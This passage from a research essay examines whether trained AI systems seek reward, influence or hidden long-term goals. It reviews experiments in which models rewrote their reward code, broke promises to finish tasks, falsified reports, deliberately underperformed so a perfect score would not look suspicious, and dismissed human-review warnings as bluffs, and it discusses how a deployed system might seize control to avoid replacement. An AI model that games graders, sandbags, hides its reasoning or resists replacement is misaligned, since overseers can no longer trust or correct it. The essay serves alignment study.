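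A schemer would probably decline as well. Carlsmith points out that it may expect to gain more by waiting, and that testers who do not know its real goal do not know what to offer it.

Accepting the offer is much stronger evidence than refusing it, because a well-meaning system would refuse, and so would a reward-seeker that did not believe the offer. Christiano had warned Ngo that developers can't just offer a high reward and assume that it will motivate the system. Mallen says a reward-seeker might doubt the offer because the developers might interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train against what it did. A reward-seeker that expects 0 from a false offer should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 70% likely to be genuine. Lowering the reward for honest work to 0.1 would reduce that threshold to 10%. A record of honesty from the developers would help too, but Mallen doubts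 that these tests will be credible by default. Researchers already disagree about whether a real model passed or failed one.

Developers may also notice a reward-seeker because it makes a reckless attempt to control its reward. The current episode is its only opportunity to get what it wants, so it may not care that people will find out afterwards. It should also be willing to show its abilities. In Carlsmith's example, developers want to know whether a model can hack into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can easily check the result and reward success, so a reward-seeker has no reason to hide the ability. A schemer might deliberately fail in order to keep it secret.

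### A system that serves one action

A reward-seeker can profit from a takeover only until its episode ends, so longer episodes make a takeover more attractive. A return-on-the-action seeker has even less opportunity, because it chooses each action only for that action's own return. Mallen thinks it would be nearly impossible to take over the world with a single action. Developers could encourage this narrower aim with MONA and then remove MONA's approval term in deployment. The system should then be just as useful as an ordinary reward-seeker.

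An AI that cares only about the reward for its current action could still cooperate across several actions, but it faces two problems. Suppose a takeover needs 100 actions, and only the last one gains control of the rewards. During the first 99, the AI has a reason to help only if it expects to reward those actions once it has control. But by then it can already secure the reward for its last action, and it gains nothing by rewarding the earlier ones. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver for a lift but has no selfish reason to pay once home. In theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that would not pay. The second problem is free-riding. If every action will receive the maximum reward whether or not it helped, the AI has a reason at each step to leave the risk of getting caught to other actions.

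Mallen does not find these obstacles very reassuring. Once the AI controls the rewards at one action, it can easily reward all its other actions too. It would do so if it cared even slightly about their rewards, or if it generally kept bargains that took little effort to keep. The safety of this target therefore depends on the AI caring, at each action, almost exclusively about that action's own reward.

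### The cost of giving a system what it wants

Some targets are also much easier to satisfy than others. In the formula for Alex, developers could raise H, the reward for cooperating, as well as lower F. If they gave a reward-seeker 0.999 whenever it appeared to behave well, and a failed attempt earned 0, it would need a 99.9% chance of success to justify an attempt. The higher number itself would take no resources to provide. An influence-seeker that wants to do the most important work in deployment would be hard to satisfy, though one that only wanted a part in reviewing code might accept a deal.

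The May post for Redwood Research explains a disadvantage of reward-seekers being easy to satisfy. An outsider, or another AI with larger ambitions, could promise a reward-seeker high reward for help in taking power. The promise would be believable if the takeover looked likely to succeed, because keeping it would take so few resources.

A system may also do serious damage without seizing anything. If it cares about the grader's judgement or any later target, it has no reason to do well in ways that nobody can check. Mallen calls the result "Potemkin work" and considers it the main near-term risk from fitness-seekers. It would affect AI safety research more than research on making AI more capable, because safety results are harder to verify. For this danger, whether the system wants the task truly done or wants somebody's approval of it matters more than which later target it pursues.

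Mallen largely agrees with Cotra about extremely capable systems. Even if people could easily give a fitness-seeker what it seeks, people are unpredictable, and a sufficiently powerful system may be able to secure that outcome more reliably by taking control. The differences between targets mostly affect how much warning developers get before that point and what they can do with it.

### How testing can select for hidden targets

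The tests developers run before releasing a model are also a form of selection. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 80 are reward-seekers, 10 are influence-seekers and 10 simply want to do their tasks well. A test that makes the models an honest offer exposes 72 of the reward-seekers, and the company discards them. The remaining 28 models are 8 reward-seekers, 10 influence-seekers and 10 well-meaning models, so the last two groups have each grown from 10% to 36% of the total. The test doesn't separate those two groups because both refuse the offer, so the company's chance of ending up with a good model depends on how common each kind was at the start.

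Retraining an exposed model carries a further risk. Mallen warns that the model may learn to disbelieve honest tests and remain a reward-seeker, or that training may replace its motive with one that tracks selection more reliably, such as a wish to be deployed. Either way, it would pass the next test. The pressure towards these outcomes is especially strong if developers watch the results of honest tests throughout training and adjust the incentives each time a test exposes a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a similar risk with other evaluations. Training on something too close to the test can teach a model to behave well in evaluations or to recognise them. The paper suggests that this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

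This resembles Christiano's answer to Ngo, except that tests replace failed takeovers. Correction removes whatever developers can see, and the motives that survive may be harder to find. But correction can also produce the intended motives, so it does not always make things worse. Mallen recommends that developers keep some evaluations out of training and study why a change in training improved the results. But if every model still fails, a company in a race has to deploy a visibly misaligned system, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors. Mallen fears that many would choose the second option.

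Mallen suggests making it safe for fitness-seekers to reveal themselves, for example by letting them do what they like in an isolated data centre afterwards. A company that did this would gain evidence of misalignment, which might justify slower and more careful development. But the company would still lack a useful system, and the next model might not accept the same terms.

### Goals that may not survive reflection

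All these comparisons assume that a system keeps the target it had at the end of training. Mallen doubts that fitness-seekers will. A desire for immediate reward gives a system little reason to preserve that desire, whereas even a weak long-term goal gives it a reason to make sure it keeps that goal. If a system with both reflects on what it wants, it may settle on the long-term goal. Reward also gives little guidance in very unfamiliar situations, and Mallen asks how a reward-seeker would respond to full control of the reward process, or to the chance to have the stars.

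An influence-seeker's behaviour could change even without much reflection. Suppose it has passed every test, and its developers have deployed it and stopped training. It only has to keep working well to stay in place, and it can gain little more influence in the near term. A slight concern for its influence in later years, which hardly affected its choices before, could then start to determine them. It might try to take control of the data centre or the company so that nobody can ever replace it.

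If most targets late in the chain tend to turn into long-term ambitions, it matters less for the final danger which one a system pursues first. This supports the convergence claim for a reason that Christiano and Cotra did not rely on. This possibility is also one reason Mallen has some doubt that systems able to take over the world would still be fitness-seekers. Another is that AI labour may by then be so plentiful that developers can shape the thinking of new systems directly, instead of rewarding them for their behaviour.

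## What experiments on language models have separated

Researchers have to find out whether a particular model seeks reward before they can ask whether that goal would survive reflection. Most of the relevant experiments on language models have used situations where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user or developer wants.

### Early experiments

One of the simplest comparisons is between solving a problem and passing its tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or alter the code that tests its answer. It is easy to check whether the model has truly succeeded in this environment, while for many other tasks it is hard or impossible. The experimenters can therefore count how often a model passes the tests without solving the problem, but the count can't show why a model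 altered the tests.

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a language model on easier tasks that rewarded milder kinds of gaming, such as agreeing with a user's political views or marking unfinished checklist items as done. They then gave it a task that was not part of the training, in which it had access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model that had not been trained on the gaming tasks never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the first model to behave well on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

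These edits could raise the reward without improving the work, so a model that cared only about the task had no reason to make them. But they occurred in only about 0.14% of attempts. One reader of the published transcripts thought the model sometimes believed the code was its real reward function, but found it confused and erratic overall. The edits may also have come from a general habit of gaming that the earlier tasks had strengthened. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, and suggest that such models treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from the task.

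In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model that tried to please reward models. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then on answers that exploited most of these biases. The model then exploited other biases that it knew about only from the documents, which shows that a model can act on what it has read about graders. Three of four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective worked out what it was. The experiment separates a reward model's judgement from what the user wants. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model that exploits reward models, because the experimenters trained this one to do so.

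### Why one instilled belief is not enough

In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to measure what a model already pursues. They used *synthetic document finetuning*, in which experimenters continue a model's training on made-up articles, memos and textbooks that present a false claim as true, until the model treats the claim as knowledge. One such claim was that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to programs that use for-loops. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, not how AI models respond, because a model might imitate the models it read about.

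If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like whatever the grader rewards and be writing comprehensions for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues call this second possibility *belief transfer*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the training might just have made comprehensions come to mind more easily.

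Belief transfer confounded the early trials, because models attributed one party's requirements to another. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the change didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

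The solution was to instil two opposing beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, and that another party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature, then

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that served D would have a negative gap. If the model were merely primed to use comprehensions, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero.

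For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate with its log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a rate already close to 0 or 100% can't move much further in that direction. Rises from 90% to 99% and from 50% to 59% are both 9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by about 1.4.

The experimenters used three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail at once. None of these makes a program more correct, so a model that cared only about working programs would have no reason to follow the grader's preferences. The experimenters set the grader against the users of AI models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation, which served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. They also set these three against one another. If the documents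 just made models more obedient to whoever they described, the gaps would grow in those pairs too. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, and the token counts for the different parties matched to within about 500.

Stating both preferences in the prompt would be much easier. Højmark and colleagues tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model. Both tended to favour the grader, but the method could not establish which did so more strongly. When the conflict was in the user's message, the gap between grader and user was 56 points for the early version and 69 for the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership was 50 and 48. When the conflict was elsewhere in the prompt, the early version had the larger gaps. With GPT-5.5, a newer model, adding one line that hinted at a hidden purpose changed a gap of 40 points in the grader's favour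 to 5 points against it.

Højmark and colleagues think the most likely cause is that models reason about what the test is for. In a few clear cases, a model recognised the stated conflict as a test and then chose against the grader. More often, its reasoning was so long and exploratory that nobody could tell which thought led to the action. The late version of o3 was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its goals.

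### Models with known targets

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version followed the party it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the other party was the user.

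The results were similar on three other sets of tasks, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and this version had learned its target less well than the other two. Training did move it towards the user on all four sets. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a positive gap is weak evidence about a single model. Comparisons between versions of one model are safer, because any bias in the documents should affect both.

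The other validation used two models that Redwood Research had trained by rewarding them for passing unit tests on coding tasks. Both had learned to tamper with the tests. The table shows the gap in the grader's favour before and after that training, averaged over the grader's three opponents. It covers only the choice between comprehensions and loops on the short Python problems.

| Model | Original | After training that produced reward hacking |
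|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The other two style choices changed in the same direction. The difference in the table agrees with Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about reward more openly.

The larger gap suggests that training taught the reward hackers something general about satisfying graders, at least in gpt-oss-120b, and not only a habit like that of the robot that grabs trash. A habit of tampering with tests would not explain why a model switches from loops to comprehensions when it learns that a grader favors them, and the documents never mentioned tampering.

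### Changes during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions against all three opponents. The estimated probability that it had grown rounded to 1.000 in each case. For the pairs without the grader, the probabilities were 0.623, 0.835 and 0.980, and the gaps changed comparatively little. But on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and user had grown was only 0.171.

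Differences in style are harmless, so the experimenters also tested a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In their main test, a model needs an editing tool to complete a coding task, but it can get the necessary permission only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The documents for one copy of the model describe a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

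| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often after reading documents that said its grader rewarded finishing the task as it had before. It did so much less often after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. This fits a model that had already assumed its grader rewarded finishing the task. The early version broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect, regardless of who was said to value it.

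The same copies took a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one. In both tests, the late version was usually honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it could have done well on an ordinary honesty test.

### Objections to the contrastive method

The late version might follow the grader more because it remembers the documents better. In the longest fifth of its reasoning on ten of the task sets, it mentioned what it had learned from them roughly 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early version. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled somebody's preference. The gap still grew against each opponent, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this left very little data from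 the early version, at most 1.1% of its answers on any of those ten task sets.

The models also reasoned almost entirely about the grader when they discussed the documents, and hardly ever mentioned what users, the leadership or EU law preferred. In many answers, then, only the grader may have come to mind, so the model may not have weighed it against the developer. Højmark and colleagues found something similar in the model they had trained to please the leadership. When asked what EU law preferred, it answered correctly only 27% of the time, although it learned the same fact perfectly when the documents contained no rival preference. They conclude that models recall best the party they aim to please. That may be right, but thinking first of the grader is a weaker form of reward-seeking than knowingly choosing it over the developer. The promise test includes at least one clear case of the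 stronger form. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues say they picked as an example, the late version recalled both parties' wishes and then broke its promise.

Graders may also be more closely associated with programming than company leaders or users are, so a model that had become better at programming might be more likely to reason about them. Højmark and colleagues propose testing this by setting the grader against the official style guide for Python, but they have not run the test. They point out that the gap also grew in scenarios other than routine programming, such as deciding whether to disable a monitoring system.

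Finetuning on the documents produces a new model, which might differ from the original in more than its beliefs. The experimenters did not compare the two models broadly on unrelated prompts. They also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find a gap in a new model may be due to a poor recipe. When they repeated one experiment five times with different samples of documents, the results varied by only 4 to 6 points, but any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents.

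In an online discussion of the study, a reader asked whether the method works only because no developer has yet used it in training, so models have had no reason to distrust what they learn from documents. One of the researchers agreed that this helps and thought developers could probably train today's models to notice false facts. So far there is little sign of suspicion. A scan of about 80,000 answers flagged possible doubts about the documents, and manual review of the flagged answers found one in which a model considered that the information might be a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that a model stated.

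The evidence for growth during training also comes from a single run of one model family, before safety training and mostly on short tasks. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks its grader wants, but not how sensitive the released o3 was or how common the effect is.

### Hints labelled "score" and "loss"

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about the same o3 training run, describes a smaller experiment. The model has to output a number, and the prompt contains a hint that odd numbers earn a reward, which conflicts with the direct instruction. The late version consistently followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3, which had been through safety training.

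During training, the model increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade", but it did not follow hints labeled "cost" or "loss". This rules out the explanation that the model acts on any conspicuous hint. Its behavior was consistent with the meanings of the labels, since a high score is good and a high loss is bad.

The late version sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that this would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. It also worked out a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. Warning it that a human would review its reasoning did not stop this entirely, and in some of these cases it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the warning was a bluff.

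The environment separates the user's instruction from a supposed grader's preference, but not a grade from a score, since the model responded to both. What it shows about the model's motive is disputed.

In the comments, one of the experimenters said that people who saw o3's reasoning often concluded that the model was just a reward-on-the-episode seeker and therefore less worrying. The experimenter thought they should instead conclude "we can't tell what it is", because a schemer thinks about reward just as often. Another commenter replied that the environment works like an honest test, and that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would follow such a crude hint, because doing so reveals misalignment that developers can easily train away.

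The experimenter gave several reasons to doubt this. The model often reasoned that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint, so it had not knowingly sacrificed its future for reward. It had also had no safety training yet, so it had little reason to expect misbehaviour to have bad consequences for it. It may even have been right not to expect them, since developers seldom respond to a minor hack with retraining that would remove a deeper goal. Finally, a schemer that had succeeded by seeking reward throughout training might keep doing so out of habit, without thinking about its long-term goal each time. The other commenter still thought that a coherent schemer would be making a serious mistake by following the hint.

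This evidence better supports the experimenter's case. Honest tests depend on what the model believes, and the late version of o3 often doubted what it was told. Nobody had shown that it expected to lose anything later by following the hint. Its behaviour is good evidence that it often put reward above instructions, but weak evidence about whether it wanted that reward for the current episode or for some further purpose.

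### Reasoning about graders

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. The paper defines *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a scenario. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work is metagaming, regardless of whether it believes it is in training or guesses correctly.

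Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training, on both alignment and ability tests. A narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model remarks that it is in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the ability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated, which increased over training when high scores would block its deployment but not when low scores would.

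In a scenario where the model could falsify its answers to a survey about seeking power, its reasoning about oversight increased, but its rate of misbehaviour ended up close to where it had started. Metagaming is therefore not the same as reward-seeking. A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, and a reward-seeker may act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them.

Safety training had uneven effects, as the table shows for three scenarios. It compares the late version with the o3 that OpenAI deployed.

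| Scenario | Metagaming, late version | Metagaming, deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that cannot be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the second scenario, the rate of misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have begun to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped putting its reasoning about graders into words. OpenAI could not yet tell which. In the third scenario, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and the deployed model's reasons seemed to include the consequences for its own deployment. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

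In the transcripts, the model did not clearly distinguish the signals in the reward process. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and it moved between "training" and "evaluation" within a single train of thought. It also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and did so more often as training went on. If the late version of o3 had a target of this kind, the target may have been too vague to correspond to any one signal.

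Højmark and colleagues cite a more specific case from another model, reported in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety). The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system pursuing the highest score an automatic grader could give would have had no reason to hold back. This model took account of a possible later judge, although it might have done so to protect its score, to avoid correction or to stay in use.

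### Signs inside the network

A model may also think about its grader without writing about it, and Anthropic has looked for signs of this in the network's internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports such signs in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 reports that Anthropic used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the network's activity, and found that the model represents easily exploited environments differently from ones that are hard to exploit. This difference grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the pattern of activity associated with graders while the model worked, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the pattern was helping to produce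 behaviour that training rewarded.

Anthropic describes the effects of this pattern as mainly superficial, affecting habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. It saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed the pattern. The model usually seemed only to expect a grade, though in some cases it seemed to act deliberately to satisfy a grader. The pattern was weaker in deployment than in the training environments where it had been common.

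Højmark and colleagues therefore treat both cards as evidence of grader awareness, not as measurements of reward-seeking. Transcripts can't show that an internal representation of the grader affects what the model does, but the suppression experiment does. It doesn't show why the model takes the grader into account. A student who knows what an examiner likes may write to suit those preferences to get a better mark, or because they seem a good guide to what the course is meant to teach.

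### The links after the grader

These studies separate the grader from the user or the developer, and some also separate test results from the task. None separates the grader's judgement from the number in the training data, or that number from a log entry, the advantage or the change in the weights. Højmark and colleagues wrote documents describing a grader that gives higher scores to certain code, so the grader's approval and the score go together.

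The experiment that comes closest to separating a log from the training data used models that graded themselves. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and received that grade as its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the training software ignored the grade and based the reward on an external measure of quality. The ignored grade resembles a side copy such as a log entry.

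If a model can always give itself a 1 and honest work earns at most r, inflating the grade gains at least 1 − r at each step. On the summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its work stayed near 0.05. A model trained on external rewards reached about 0.20. The self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they were the reward and by about 0.55 when training ignored them. Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 gap as ordinary overconfidence. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the grades that training ignored were barely inflated or were too low.

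So training inflated a number much more when that number was the reward. The theory of screening off predicts this result, which resembles REALab's finding that agents learn to corrupt whatever reading trains them. But the result concerns what training reinforces, not what the trained model then pursues. A model that awards itself a 1 every time may be pursuing a high number, or it may only have learned to write "1" at the end. To find out, experimenters would have to tell the trained model that its grade no longer counted and that some other number did, and see whether its behaviour changed. Africa and Ting also warn that a more aware model might inflate even a grade that training ignored, if it expected people to use the grade to decide whether to deploy it.

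The contrastive method could in principle reach the later links. One copy of a model would learn that comprehensions raise the number in the log while loops raise the number in the training data, and another copy would learn the reverse. With L for the log and N for the training data, the gap would be

R(L_f, N_¬f) − R(L_¬f, N_f)

A negative gap would mean that the model follows the number used in training. The same design could also separate the grader's verdict from the stored number by describing a fault that changes some scores after the grader gives them.

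However, a gap near zero would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues chose the grader, the user and the developer because they expected any capable model to have a clear idea of each. They warn that the measurement may pick up only noise if the documents rely on distinctions the model does not make. A model that uses "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably may have no settled preference between a number in a log and the same number in the training data.
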